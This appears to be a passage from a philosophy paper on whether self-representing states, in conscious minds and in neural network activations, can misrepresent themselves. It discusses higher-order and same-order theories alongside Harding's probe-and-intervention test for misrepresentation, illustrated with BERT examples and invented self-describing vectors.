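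A wrong answer doesn't show which part of the process failed. If someone reports an orientation of 25 degrees when the true one is 30, then according to Pohl and colleagues, the brain may have represented 25, or it may have represented 30 and something later interfered.

### Does a representation have to be able to err?

Harding's operational definitions for language models require that a representation could, at least in principle, misrepresent. Yetman leaves this requirement out. The usual reason for it is that correct representation explains success and misrepresentation explains failure, but Yetman thinks this connection is too loose to justify it. Someone who reads an accurate map of Toronto with the compass reversed will get lost repeatedly, while a map that gets only the highways right will serve a driver who never leaves them as well as a perfect map would. Yetman adds that knowledge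 represents the world and yet can't be false, since nobody can know something untrue.

The maps show that accuracy and success don't always go together. They don't show that a representation might be incapable of error, since the highway map has most of its streets in the wrong place. And although knowledge can't be false, the belief involved usually could have been if the world had been different. Yetman's examples support a more modest conclusion, that we can often recognise a representation without first finding out how it could go wrong.

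That seems right for maps, but doubtful for states about themselves. If the ocean pattern's strength is both the state and the feature it represents, it easily meets the first of Yetman's four conditions, because every state carries complete information about itself. Later layers can exploit that information, and if they make words about the sea more likely in proportion to the strength, the strength arguably meets the other conditions too. Almost any activation that a network uses would then represent its own strength.

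Yetman could reply that a representation is a proxy, and that nothing is a proxy for itself. That would exclude the unwanted cases without mentioning error, but it would also rule out self-representation except where one part of a state stands in for another.

A weaker notion of representation does not allow for error. At the most permissive of the three levels that Baker and colleagues describe, a state represents anything it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. Egan traces a similar contrast to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who distinguished "merely representing" from a robust notion that allows misrepresentation.

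At the next level, Baker and colleagues allow for error by considering what the system needs to do. People sometimes see faces in electrical outlets. If a brain area responds to both faces and outlets, then on the weak notion it correctly represents "a face or an outlet". If we assume that its task is to find other people, its response to an outlet is a mistake. But the researcher supplies that assumption, and Baker and colleagues concede that disputes about the task can't be settled at this level. At their strictest level, researchers look at how the system actually uses the state. They regard the levels as suited to different kinds of research, and someone who only wants to know what information a layer contains may never need to mention error. But the weak notion doesn't help pick out self-representing states, because it would count every state that varies as one.

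The accounts based on function do better, at least for a state with parts, since one number can have the function of matching another and fail to match it. They help much less with an undivided state. Suppose the whole state is a single number *x*, and later layers make words about the sea more likely in proportion to it. The success of those layers may depend on whether the text is about the sea, but it doesn't depend on *x* having any value other than the one it has. We could invent layers that treat *x* as representing its own value as *x*², which would be correct only when *x* is 0 or 1. But for training to give *x* that content, the network would have to do better at 0 and 1 *because* *x* equals its own square there, and it is hard to think of a task that would reward this.

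## How self-representational theories of consciousness treat error

Theories of consciousness may need to rule out the kind of error that accounts of content must allow. If a conscious experience can misrepresent itself, an experience of green might represent itself as an experience of blue, and it isn't obvious which colour the person would then see. This problem first arose for higher-order theories, because they explain consciousness with two separate states that can easily conflict.

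### Green, blue or nothing

Suppose Anna looks at a ball. Her visual system represents it as green, but her higher-order state represents her as seeing blue. If she experiences green, the higher-order state contributes nothing to the character of her experience, and if she experiences blue, the visual state contributes nothing. The higher-order state could also be empty, meaning that it represents Anna as seeing blue when she has no visual state at all.

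The philosopher Alex Byrne argued that such cases undermine higher-order theories' explanation of consciousness. *Phenomenal consciousness with infallible self-representation* (Kidd, 2009) quotes his description of their strategy, which is to build conscious states entirely out of nonconscious ones. On this account, a nonconscious visual state becomes conscious because a thought is about it. But in the empty version there is only the thought. If Anna still has the experience of seeing blue, then one unconscious thought is enough, and the relation between two states no longer explains why the experience is conscious.

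Karen Neander's version concerns the division of labour between the states. The visual state is supposed to supply the colour and the higher-order state the awareness of it, but when they disagree, the higher-order state seems to supply both. Higher-order theories start from the idea that a mental state isn't conscious unless its owner is aware of it. Neander also argues, as Raymont (2005) reports in *From HOTs to Self-Representing States*, that this idea loses its point if any awareness will do, however mistaken. Suppose a higher-order state represents someone's ticklish feeling as a headache. For that person it is just like having a headache, so it would be strange to say that the tickle is conscious.

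Raymont thinks the empty case, in which a higher-order state represents a visual state that doesn't exist, is a bigger problem for the standard higher-order theory than a mismatch between two existing states. If everything seems to Anna exactly as it would if she saw blue, she must be in some conscious state. It can't be a visual state, because she has none, and it can't be her higher-order state, because on the standard theory a state is conscious only if another state represents it, and nothing represents this one. Raymont adds that someone who represents herself as having a headache when she has none would presumably still reach for aspirin. If the higher-order state causes this behavior as well as the apparent pain, it is hard to say why it isn't itself a headache.

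David Rosenthal, the main defender of the standard theory, accepts that the higher-order state determines what Anna's experience is like, so for her it is like seeing blue. In *Misrepresentation and Mental appearance* (2018), he replies that her visual state still has many other effects. For example, it can affect how quickly she responds to the next thing she sees, even if she is never aware of the state. In his view, insisting that the visual state must also determine what her experience is like assumes the rival first-order theory, on which the same properties explain both visual processing and awareness.

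Rosenthal also argues that mismatches actually happen. One example is the dental patient who mistakes a harmless sensation for pain. Patients who learn of the mistake feel only vibration and fear when the drilling resumes, yet they still remember the earlier sensation as pain. Similarly, a glance at a crowd may leave us with an impression of red and blue shirts but of no particular shades, although our visual states presumably represent particular shades. And a painful stimulus feels worse to people who think someone inflicted it on purpose.

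The impression of the crowd leaves out the exact shades but doesn't get them wrong. In the example of deliberate pain, Rosenthal assumes that the same stimulus produces the same pain, so any difference must lie in our awareness of it. But the belief about the other person might have changed the pain itself. The dental patients are the strongest of these examples, though quotational theories place their mistake elsewhere.

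Gottlieb (2020), in *On ambitious higher-order theories of consciousness*, suggests avoiding the empty version by denying that the visual state was ever the conscious one. On this view, Anna is conscious because she is in the higher-order state, and the object of her awareness is herself. She exists, but she is wrong about herself in one respect, just as she would be wrong about a green table if she took it to be brown. Changing the target from the visual state to the person turns an empty representation into a misrepresentation. On this view, the higher-order state is also sufficient by itself, as Byrne claims, and the theory never needed a relation between two states.

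### Two parts of one state

A state that represents itself must exist, so a self-representational theory seems to rule out at least the error of representing a state that doesn't exist. But states don't cause themselves, so an undivided state that represents itself fits badly with causal accounts of representation. In *The Same-Order Monitoring Theory of Consciousness*, Kriegel (2007) therefore divides the conscious state, M, into two parts, M◊, which represents the world, and M*, which represents M◊.

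Kriegel needs something to hold the two parts of a conscious state together, because calling them one state doesn't make them one. He distinguishes a *sum*, which exists whenever its parts do, from a *complex*, which exists only while its parts stand in a certain relation. His example of a complex is the state of Hawaii, which would cease to exist if its government dissolved for good, even though all the islands would remain. In a conscious state, the relation comes from a process of integration, perhaps something like the one that combines the sight and sound of a passing car.

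The sum of a perception and a representation of it isn't enough to make the perception conscious. Someone could unconsciously perceive an object in a blind part of her visual field and prompt herself to make a judgement about that perception. She would then have both the perception and a representation of it, but the perception still wouldn't be conscious. According to Kriegel, this is because no process has combined the two.

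In the vector (6, 2, 9), the first number is the ocean pattern's actual strength and the third is its claimed strength. These two numbers form a sum just by both being in the vector, but to form a complex they would also have to interact in some way. Later layers do use them together when they subtract one from the other, but those layers could stop doing so while both numbers stayed in the vector. It is unclear whether the subtraction amounts to integration in Kriegel's sense. Kriegel expects integration to give the whole causal powers that a mere sum lacks, so the difference should be testable.

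Levine doubts that integration can make Kriegel's M* and M◊ a single mental state in which one part represents the other. When the visual system combines "red" with "square", it produces a new representation of one thing that is both. If M* and M◊ combined in the same way, there would no longer be a separate part representing another part. If they instead keep their separate contents, Levine sees no clear reason to count them as one mental state, however closely the underlying brain activity is linked.

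If the integration works, there is no conscious state without an M◊ for M* to represent, which rules out emptiness. But Anna's M* might still represent M◊ as representing a blue ball when M◊ represents a green one. In the book that Levine reviews, Kriegel says that when the two contents differ, the self-directed one determines the quality of the experience. So Anna's experience is like seeing blue, as Rosenthal would also say.

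Levine also questions how much the guarantee against emptiness achieves. M* might occur without M◊, in which case there would be no complex and, by Kriegel's definition, no conscious state. But if M* determines what an experience of blue is like, it is unclear why anything would be different for Anna when M* occurs alone. Kriegel could consistently answer that M* affects experience only as part of a complex, but the theory would then need to explain what the presence of M◊ contributes, given that M◊ needn't even represent the right colour.

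### Representing the whole by representing a part

The model also doesn't yet show that the conscious state M represents *itself*, because M* represents M◊, which is only part of M. Kriegel's solution is *indirect representation*. M* might represent M by representing M◊, as a painting can represent a cabinet by representing its front door.

Kriegel lists four difficulties with this idea. First, the difference between direct and indirect representation needs explaining. Second, it isn't clear that the difference applies to states as well as to objects like cabinets. Third, the idea has to explain when a representation of a part extends to the whole and when it doesn't. Fourth, what a state represents only indirectly may not show up in experience. Kriegel's distinction between complexes and sums offers an answer to the third difficulty. A cabinet's door and frame must fit together for the cabinet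 to work as a cabinet, so a picture of the door can also be a picture of the cabinet, which would not be true of a picture of one member of a mere sum.

Phillips (2014), in *Indirect representation and the self-representational theory of consciousness*, argues against the principle behind this answer, which is that anything that represents a highly integrated part of a complex thereby represents the complex. Kriegel finds it natural to say that we see an apple by seeing its front surface. Phillips argues that the principle has counterexamples. A fuel gauge, for instance, represents how full the tank is but not the car as a whole, even though the tank is connected to the pump, the engine and the frame, and the car wouldn't work without it. Phillips also argues that we can explain why someone seems to represent the whole apple without appealing to indirect representation. Levine suggests another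 explanation of such cases. Perhaps we see the front of a house and, on that basis, represent the whole house in thought, which would involve two representations, neither of them indirect.

This dispute matters less to the question of error than one might expect. If the third number in (6, 2, 9) represents the first as 9 when it is actually 6, one part of the vector misrepresents another. If indirect representation exists, the vector also misrepresents itself, as a state that contains an ocean pattern of strength 9. But the second error comes entirely from the first. The later layers would still subtract and get −3 whether or not the third number also represented the whole vector. So an experiment that detects the error could show that one part misrepresents another, but it couldn't show that Kriegel is right to count this as a state representing itself.

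### Is one state any better than two?

In *Same old, same old* (2008), Josh Weisberg argued that the self-representational theory has no explanatory advantage over the higher-order theory. Both theories, he argued, explain an experience in terms of a part that represents and a part that is represented. Once the two can disagree, the representing part determines what the experience is like, and the quality it should have represented plays no role. Putting both parts inside one state, as the self-representational theory does, doesn't change that.

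Rosenthal makes the same point in terms of properties. "Represents itself as an experience of blue" and "is an experience of green" are different properties, and a single state can have both. He grants that on Kriegel's theory the self-directed content can't occur without the state it is about, but calls this difference trivial. Raymont would disagree, since the argument about the missing conscious state works only in the empty version, where the state being represented doesn't exist. If Kriegel's theory excludes that version, it avoids an objection that the standard theory faces. It is still open to Neander's objection, which requires only a mismatch between how a state represents itself and what it is.

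The philosopher Robert Van Gulick tries to exclude mismatches by relying mainly on integration. On his view, a state becomes conscious when the mind recruits it into a large, unified state that influences many other mental processes, and the organisation of the large state makes it self-aware. Van Gulick says that this structure prevents any "problematic mismatch". Kidd objects that Van Gulick doesn't explain which mismatches would be problematic, or how the structure prevents partial ones.

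The view that integration alone makes a state conscious also faces a difficulty. Weisberg describes a person whose jealousy affects their moods, judgements, speech and even heartbeat, although they have no idea that they are jealous. The jealousy seems unconscious despite its wide influence on the person's mind. One could reply that the person feels the jealousy without recognising it, but Kidd doubts that this would settle other cases, such as images that people see too briefly to notice.

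Rocco Gennaro says that the self-directed part of an ordinary conscious state cannot be wrong. Mistakes occur only in introspection, when a further thought takes the conscious state as its object. For example, I may introspect and conclude that I am angry when I am really jealous. This fits the common experience of misjudging our own feelings, but Kidd complains that Gennaro asserts the infallibility without explaining it. As Rosenthal notes, a higher-order theorist could add the same assertion to a two-state theory. So even if Gennaro's answer works, it doesn't give the one-state theory an advantage.

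### Kidd's search for an infallible content

Kidd thinks that self-representation should be infallible and that we can explain why. On what Kidd calls the traditional notion of an experience's quality, having an experience of blue is the same thing as being aware of its blueness in the usual background way, so neither can occur without the other. Even a partial mismatch breaks this connection, so Kriegel's guarantee against emptiness isn't enough for Kidd.

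But Kidd also wants a naturalistic theory. On naturalistic accounts, whether a representation is true is contingent, because representation depends on relations, such as causation, that might not have held. So Kidd needs a self-representation that *could* have been wrong but never is in the actual world. The explanation must also depend partly on the structure of the conscious state, not only on the logic of its content.

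Descriptive content doesn't meet these requirements, because a description applies to whatever has certain properties, and that may not be the state that contains the description. "An experience of blue" applies to any experience of blue, whoever has it and whenever. "The most vivid experience of blue" applies to only one, but that one may have occurred last year. Similarly, if part of a vector in a network represented "the strongest ocean pattern in this text", it might be about a pattern at a different token position.

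Kidd needs a content that picks out the right state directly. One option, which Kidd associates with Bertrand Russell, makes the content identical with its object. If the state is an experience of green, the content includes that very experience, along with its greenness, so without the state there is no content. Error is then logically impossible, because this view supplies the missing premise of the argument from identity, that a state represents itself as having a property only by having it.

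Kidd rejects the view because it would make a self-representation of this kind accurate in every possible world. Causal relations are usually thought to be contingent, so they couldn't ground a match that holds necessarily. Someone who thinks causal relations are necessary could avoid this problem, but Kidd doesn't want to depend on such a controversial claim.

The necessity is a problem for a naturalist only if self-representation must be the same kind of thing as the representations that naturalistic theories set out to explain, like Joan's belief that a fox is a cat. Necessity alone is compatible with naturalism, since a blue swatch necessarily has the colour it exemplifies and is still an ordinary physical object. Kidd does assume that self-representation must be of the same kind, and with reason, because the project was meant to explain consciousness through representation in the ordinary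 sense.

### "I am here now"

Kidd's own proposal uses *indexicals*, words like "I", "here" and "now" that refer to different things on different occasions. The philosopher David Kaplan distinguished two aspects of their meaning. The *character* of "I" is the rule that it refers to whoever is using it, and this rule is the same for everybody. Its *content* on a particular occasion depends on who that is. "I am blue" has the same character for Jones and Smith, but when Jones says it, the content concerns Jones.

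Some sentences are true whenever anyone uses them because of their character, even though they aren't necessary truths. If Jones says "I am here now" in Paris, Jones can't be mistaken. But Jones is saying that Jones is in Paris at that time, which could have been false, since Jones could have stayed at home.

On Kidd's view, a rule of this kind makes the self-directed part of a conscious state represent the qualities of whatever state occurs with it in the same complex. If Anna's visual state is green, the self-directed part has a content about a green state, and if her visual state had been blue, the content would have been about a blue one. If the self-directed part ever occurred outside a complex, the rule would give it no content to contribute to her experience, much as "you" refers to nobody in an empty room. So neither emptiness nor a partial mismatch can occur inside a complex. Unlike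 Russell's view, Kidd's keeps the content distinct from the state it is about, so the same content could fail to be true in other circumstances.

This is ingenious, but it uses a weak sense of "could have been wrong". What Jones said in Paris could have been false, even though Jones could never have said "I am here now" by mistake. Accounts of content usually require that a representation can actually occur when it is false, as Joan's belief about the cat can when she is looking at a fox. If the self-directed part of Anna's state always takes its content from whatever accompanies it, it can't be wrong in this way. Kidd does say that in some possible world a self-representation misrepresents the state alongside it, but if the same rule applies in that world, the content changes to match that state there too.

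Kidd's self-representation resembles the layers that recalibrate the third number on every run, because in both cases a fixed rule makes the content follow the actual value. Kidd suggests that the natural forces that shape other biological functions might also have shaped this rule. That may be so, but something with a function can ordinarily fail to perform it, and Kidd doesn't describe what would count as failure for the rule.

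A post on a philosophy blog, *Same-Order Theories and the Failure of Phenomenal Intimacy*, makes a different objection, that a higher-order theorist could use the same device. A separate higher-order thought might represent Anna as being in a "red*" state, where "red*", like "here", takes its meaning from the occasion. The post adds that a self-representation with no target would still exist in some possible world, and we could again ask what it is like to have it. Kidd's rule answers the second point, because under it a self-directed part that occurs alone has no content. But the first point seems right. A two-state theorist only has to replace "in the same complex" with "in the same person at the same time". The rule would then exclude error just as well, and the complex would no longer give the one-state theory an advantage.

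The post also mentions that learning a word like "tannin" seems to change how wine tastes, which might bear on the larger dispute. The new concept might change the taste state itself or only the higher-order thoughts about it. If the taste state stayed the same, that would support the idea that higher-order thoughts determine what experience is like.

### What a missing error would mean

These theories are about people, but they lead to different expectations when applied to a network. In the state (6, 2, 6), the claimed strength of the ocean pattern is correct. Suppose an experimenter changes the first number to 4 and leaves the third alone.

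On both Rosenthal's theory and Kriegel's, the state could now be wrong about its own strength. Any later process that relies on the self-directed part should behave as if the strength were still 6, while a process that uses the pattern directly, for example to choose words about the sea, should respond to the new strength of 4. Kriegel's theory also makes a prediction about integration: if the experimenter broke the link between the two parts without changing their values, the state should lose some effect that neither part has by itself. Rosenthal's theory doesn't require such an effect.

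Kidd's theory implies that the self-directed part would represent 4 as soon as the first number changed. If later layers kept treating the strength as 6, Kidd's rule wouldn't describe this state. Kidd could reply that the theory covers only conscious complexes and that this isn't one. That reply is reasonable if there is some independent way to recognise a complex. Otherwise Kidd could dismiss any error this way. Van Gulick would also need an independent way to recognise the states his theory covers.

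Gennaro's theory allows mistakes in introspection. If we ask a language model about its own state and it answers wrongly, Gennaro can attribute the mistake to a later, introspective state and still hold that the original state was right about itself. A wrong answer therefore isn't a counterexample to the theory, although a mismatch inside the original state would be.

If researchers make many such changes and never find a mismatch, someone who accepts Harding's requirement that a representation must be able to misrepresent will start to doubt that the state represents itself. Kidd would expect this result from a conscious state. Rosenthal could accept it too, because higher-order theories allow misrepresentation without implying that it ever happens.

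Finding no mismatch would not by itself be evidence for Kidd's theory, because we would expect that result whether the state represented itself infallibly or didn't represent itself at all. But if later layers really do treat 6 as the pattern's strength when the strength is 4, then one part of the state misrepresents another. That would fit Kriegel's model and count against any theory on which such a part is infallible, though it wouldn't show that the state is conscious.

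A defender of infallible self-representation would need evidence that the self-directed part has content at all. One could repeatedly change the pattern's actual strength and check whether later layers' use of the self-directed part changes with it. One could then break the link between the two parts. If Kidd is right, the self-directed part should lose its content, and later layers should stop using it as a measure of the pattern's strength. If they kept using the old value, the part would still have content, which could now be false.

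## A test for misrepresentation, applied to a state that is its own subject

Harding proposes testing whether a neural network activation misrepresents something by correcting what it represents, changing nothing else, and seeing whether the output improves. She designed the test for activations that represent something about the input, such as whether a word is a noun. An activation that represents itself is harder to test, because correcting it also changes what it represents.

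### A system, a task and a property

In Harding's framework, a system S performs a task D, which consists of a finite set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. An *encoder* turns an input s into an activation vector h(s), and a *decoder* turns h(s) into the output S(s). In a transformer, the encoder is the layers below the state, and the decoder, which is the downstream reader, is the layers above it.

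Z is a property of inputs that has a finite set of possible labels. Each input has a true distribution p(s), which gives each label a probability. In the BERT example, the model may have rejected "John danced waltzes across the room" because it treated "waltzes" as a verb. Z is then the word's part of speech, and p(s) gives "noun" a probability of 1 and every other label 0.

Harding has three criteria for a network's activations to represent Z:

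- *Information*: across the inputs of the task, the activations carry information about Z.
- *Use*: the system uses this information to perform the task.
- *Misrepresentation*: it is possible, at least in principle, for an activation to misrepresent Z.

Philosophers of cognitive science widely accept something like these criteria, and Harding treats them as building blocks for a theory of representation. She adds a way to measure each of them, mostly with probes.

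A probe for Z is a function g that takes an activation and returns a probability for each label. Researchers train it on some inputs and test it on others, and it counts as successful if its average loss on the test inputs is low enough. The loss is high when the probe gives the right label a low probability. A successful probe establishes Information because of how the loss relates to *mutual information*:

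I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the label Z before seeing the activation h, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty afterwards. No probe's expected loss can be lower than H(Z | h), so a low loss means that little uncertainty remains and the activations carry a lot of information about Z.

### Why one activation carries no information by itself

Mutual information doesn't let us say that the activation for this one sentence carries the information that "waltzes" is a verb, because it measures how two things vary together and a single activation doesn't vary. If h always had this value, learning it would reduce nobody's uncertainty about anything. Similarly, an observer learns nothing from a lantern in a church tower without knowing what two lanterns, or none, would have meant.

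Harding therefore defines the information in a single activation relative to the particular successful probe g used to decode it. The amount is −H(g(h(s))), the negative of the uncertainty in the probe's output. With two labels, it ranges from −1 bit, when the probe gives each label a probability of 0.5, to 0, when the probe gives one label a probability of 1. A probability of 0.99 for one label yields about −0.08 bits.

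The amount of information an activation carries, relative to a probe, doesn't depend on whether the probe is right. If a probe assigns a probability of 99 per cent to "waltzes" being a verb, the activation carries almost as much information relative to that probe as it could, whether or not the word is a verb. A theory of error needs a measure like this because a false message can be as definite as a true one.

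### Probes in place of the decoder

The decoder's own decoding is the one that matters. We can list every sum and product the decoder computes and still not know which of them amount to treating "waltzes" as a verb. If the decoder began by calculating an explicit probability for each part of speech, we could look at those numbers, but real networks process many properties at once and rarely represent them so explicitly.

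Harding uses probes as proxies for the decoder. She considers the set of all successful probes that plausibly decode Z the way the decoder does, and requires an intervention to have the right effect on all of them. She provisionally suggests that the probes should be linear, since there is evidence that networks often read information linearly, and no larger than necessary. Which other probes belong in the set is an open problem.

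An intervention a replaces the activation h(s) with an altered vector a(h(s)). Harding compares probabilities before and after the intervention using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p ‖ q), which is 0 when the distributions p and q are the same and grows as q departs from p. In the conditions below, g is any probe in the set for Z, and k is any probe in the corresponding set for another property, Y.

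- *Ablate*: the intervention makes every probe for Z less certain. H(g(a(h(s)))) > H(g(h(s))).
- *Control*: it leaves the answers about Y nearly unchanged. D(k(h(s)) ‖ k(a(h(s)))) ≈ 0.
- *Modify*: it moves every probe for Z closer to a chosen distribution q. D(q ‖ g(a(h(s)))) < D(q ‖ g(h(s))).

An ablate intervention meets the first condition for Z and the control condition for every other property. If it worsens the output in an expected way, the system was using the information about Z. A modify intervention meets the third condition and the same control condition. A *correct* intervention is a modify intervention whose chosen distribution, q, is the true distribution, p(s).

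When "waltzes" is in fact a noun, D(p(s) ‖ g(h(s))) reduces to minus the logarithm of the probability the probe gives to "noun". If an intervention raises that probability from 0.2 to 0.7, the divergence falls from 2.32 bits to 0.51. The condition requires only that the divergence fall for every probe, so a small change to the vector may be enough, and small changes are less likely to disturb other properties.

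Harding can then define error. *An activation h(s) misrepresents Z if and only if applying a correct intervention to h(s) improves the output S(s) in an expected way.*

To apply this to BERT, we would alter one of its activations so that every part-of-speech probe gives "noun" a higher probability, while the outputs of probes for other properties stay the same. If that activation misrepresented the word, BERT should now give a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical. If it doesn't, we can try this at other layers and positions.

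An earlier version of Harding's paper required only that the output improve. She added "in an expected way" after a referee described a model that must continue "the man with the children". Suppose the model gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. Removing information about whether the subject is singular should move both towards 50 per cent. If the model switches to "was" instead, its output may be worse, but the change has nothing to do with grammatical number. Improvements can also mislead. An intervention that made BERT classify every sentence as grammatical would fix its classification of the waltzes sentence without correcting anything about nouns.

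### Errors that the test misses

Harding says informally that an incorrect representation leads the decoder to process the input as though it had a label it lacks, which typically, "though not always", harms performance. Her definition is narrower, since it counts an activation as wrong only if correcting it improves performance. BERT might represent "waltzes" as a verb and still produce the right output for the sentence for some other reason. Correcting the activation would then improve little, so the definition would not count it as an error.

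One response is to run the test on other tasks, where the same mistake might matter. But Yetman objects to making representation relative to a task. A map of Toronto helps explain how someone gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, and how they get between any other two points in the city. If we say only that they have a representation *for this trip*, we lose that general explanation. This seems a fair objection to a task-relative definition of representation, but less so to a task-relative test. A map that is right only about the highways won't mislead a driver who stays on them, but getting lost on a side street would reveal its errors. Likewise, improvement after a correction is good evidence of an error, but a lack of improvement is weak evidence of accuracy.

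The test can also fail because probes are imperfect proxies. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) reports an example involving subject control, as in "Ann promised Bob to leave", where Ann is the one who is to leave. In a model with 14 billion parameters, a probe identified the right person every time, but the model's own answers were right only 79.2 per cent of the time. Applying the model's output layer to its activations also gave 79.2 per cent. Anyone who relied on the probe would therefore miss the model's errors and conclude that nothing needed correcting.

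*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined only trials that a model had answered wrongly. On one task, a linear probe recovered the right answer from the final layer with 73.9 per cent accuracy, 37 times the rate expected by chance. So whether the final state counts as wrong depends on whether we judge it by the probe's result or by the model's output.

Probes can also overlook information that a network does use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision models that count objects. In the middle layers, probes could recover little about the count from the vectors at the objects' positions, but swapping those vectors changed the model's answer. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the vectors at those positions, but swapping them no longer affected the answer. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied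 a probe that separates true statements from false ones. They found that the features most closely aligned with the probe need not be the ones that drive the model's behaviour, and concluded that only interventions can identify which features do.

### How good are real interventions?

Interventions also have problems. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) measures two quantities that closely match Harding's conditions. *Completeness* is how fully an intervention changes its target property, as in the modify condition, and *selectivity* is how little it changes other properties, as in the control condition.

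They used BERT and sentences such as "the boy with the keys [blank] the door", where the verb has to agree with "boy". The interventions targeted the grammatical number of the subject (singular or plural) and were meant to leave the number of the nearby noun, "keys", alone. They trained one set of probes to carry out the interventions and another set, on different sentences, to check the results, so that the interventions were not evaluated with the same probes that produced them.

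No method was reliable at every layer, and there was a trade-off between completeness and selectivity. Methods that changed a property's value were far more reliable than methods that tried to erase the property. This is encouraging for Harding's test of misrepresentation, which changes a property's value, but less so for her test of use, which relies on erasing information. The more reliable methods also had larger effects on BERT's behaviour. But Canby and colleagues checked only one other property, while the control condition covers all other properties. Harding accepts that researchers can check only a limited number in practice.

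*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to intervene on a model's activations without training a probe, because a probe's boundary between singular and plural may differ from the model's. To change the continuation of "The key" from "is" to "are", the method calculates which change to the activation most increases the probability of "are" relative to "is". This was more reliable than earlier methods on the paper's standard tests.

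Choosing an intervention because it makes the right output more likely is a good way to control a model but a poor way to test for misrepresentation. The better output isn't evidence that the activation was wrong, because we chose the intervention to produce that output. Almost any mistake would count as misrepresentation under such a test, including one that arose entirely in the layers above. The correction has to target what the activation represents, and we can't have chosen it to produce the improvement we cite as evidence.

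Another common method copies in the activation from a different input. To correct BERT's activation for "waltzes", we could substitute the one it produces for a similar sentence with a more familiar noun. Harding points out that this assumes the second activation is accurate, which is the kind of thing we are trying to test. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) also found that many types of intervention push activations outside the range a network normally produces. A strange output may therefore reflect a strange input to the later layers.

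### When correcting a claim changes the fact

Despite these difficulties, "waltzes" remains a noun in the BERT example whatever anyone does to BERT. The state of the board is likewise independent of the model in experiments on Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes how researchers can edit the activations that represent a square, say from black to white, after which the model's predicted moves change to match the edited board. The edit makes the model wrong about the actual board, because the moves played so far still determine what is on it.

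Now let Z be a property of h itself, such as its length. The true value of Z then depends on the numbers that the intervention changes, not only on the input.

Sentences that state their own letter count have this problem. "This sentence has thirty letters" is false, because it has 28. If we correct it to "This sentence has twenty-eight letters", the longer number word brings the total to 33, so the error grows from two to five. Correcting it again gives "This sentence has thirty-three letters", which is true.

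If we judged the first sentence by whether a single correction made it more accurate, we would wrongly conclude that it had no error. Harding's test could fail in the same way, because setting a state's claimed value to its old actual value could make the output worse even if the state did misrepresent itself.

### A vector that states its own length

The invented vector that represents its own length shows how this works with activations. Let v = (3, 4, z), so its length is √(25 + z²). This time the reader treats √2 × z as that length and divides v by it to get a vector of length 1.

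When z is 5, the claimed length and the actual length, √50, are both 7.07, so the reader gets a vector of length 1, as it should. When z is 6, the claimed length is 8.49 but the actual length is √61, or 7.81, so the reader divides by too much and gets a vector of length 0.92.

Following Harding, we would correct the claim to 7.81 by setting z to 5.52. But z is part of the vector, so the vector is now shorter, at 7.45. The claim is closer to the truth but still too high. We can correct it again, and keep going:

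| Corrections made | z | Claimed length | Actual length | Length of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 | 8.49 | 7.81 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 5.52 | 7.81 | 7.45 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 5.27 | 7.45 | 7.26 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 5.14 | 7.26 | 7.17 | 0.99 |
| Limit | 5.00 | 7.07 | 7.07 | 1.00 |

Each correction replaces z² with (25 + z²)/2, so it halves the difference between z² and 25. That difference is 11 at first, then 5.5, then 2.75, and it tends to 0. We could also have found the answer directly by solving for the z that makes the claim true. If 2z² = 25 + z², then z² = 25, and since a length can't be negative, z = 5.

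Harding's definition gives the right result for this vector, since even the first correction improves the output. But that depends on the reader's code. Suppose the reader treats z itself as the length of v, as in the first version of this example, so that no accurate state exists. If z starts at 5, repeated corrections raise it to 7.07, 8.66, 10 and so on without end. The length of the output falls from 1.41 to 1.22, 1.15 and 1.12, approaching 1 but never reaching it. Every correction improves the output, so Harding's definition correctly counts every one of these states as misrepresenting its length. But "correction" loses part of its usual meaning here, because there is no correct state to move towards.

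Arguably, z can represent the vector's length even though it can never do so accurately. The reader uses z as the length, and the error shrinks as a fraction of the length as z grows, so the code could be a useful approximation. It is harder to see how a network would come to use the code if z were typically small and the errors large.

The same vector can also show how errors cancel. With z at 6 and the original code, the output is about 8 per cent too short. If a fault in a later layer enlarges its input by about 9 per cent, the final result has a length of 1. Setting z to 5 would then make the claim true but the final result worse, with a length of 1.09. On Harding's definition, the state (3, 4, 6) would therefore not be misrepresenting its length, even though the reader still divides by 8.49 when the length is 7.81.

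### Leaving the claim out of the fact

If z represented only the length of (3, 4), as in the arrow example, one correction would be enough, because that length is 5 whatever z is. If the reader divides the first two numbers by z, changing z from 6 to 5 raises the length of the result from 0.83 to 1.

Engineers use the same trick for checksums on the internet. A checksum is a number that the sender calculates from the data so that the receiver can detect damage. It travels in the same packet as the data it covers, so a calculation over the whole packet would depend on its own result. *Computing the Internet Checksum* (Braden, Borman and Partridge, 1988) gives the standard procedure, in which the sender sets the checksum field to zero, does the calculation, and then fills in the field.

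In a network that works like this, one part represents another, as in Kriegel's account of a conscious state. It is debatable whether the *state* then represents itself, but its errors are much easier to test. The vector that represents its own full length is more clearly about itself, but it is harder to correct.

A third kind of reader calculates the length of v directly, as √(9 + 16 + z²), and divides v by it. The output has a length of 1 whether z is 5, 6 or 600. Like the layers that subtract a number from itself, this reader uses no claimed value that could be wrong, so no correction could improve its output.

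If we look only at accurate states, we can't tell this reader from the one that uses √2 × z. Both divide by 7.07 when z is 5. When z is 6, this reader divides by 7.81 and the other by 8.49. So to test whether a state represents its own length, an experimenter has to produce a state in which that representation would be false.

### Probes that find the fact instead of the claim

Probes are also less useful for testing how a state represents its own properties, because every state contains complete information about itself. For example, if Z is the length of h, then H(Z | h) = 0, so every activation vector meets the Information criterion for its own length.

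Suppose we train probes on accurate states, in which z equals the length of the vector formed by the first two numbers. One probe might learn to compute √2 × z, and another might learn to measure the length of the whole vector. Both would be right on every training example and on every test example drawn from the same states. But for (3, 4, 6), the first would return the claimed length, 8.49, and the second would return the actual length, 7.81. On Harding's account, the reader interprets an activation in a certain way only if every suitable probe does, so the interpretation would be undefined when these two disagree.

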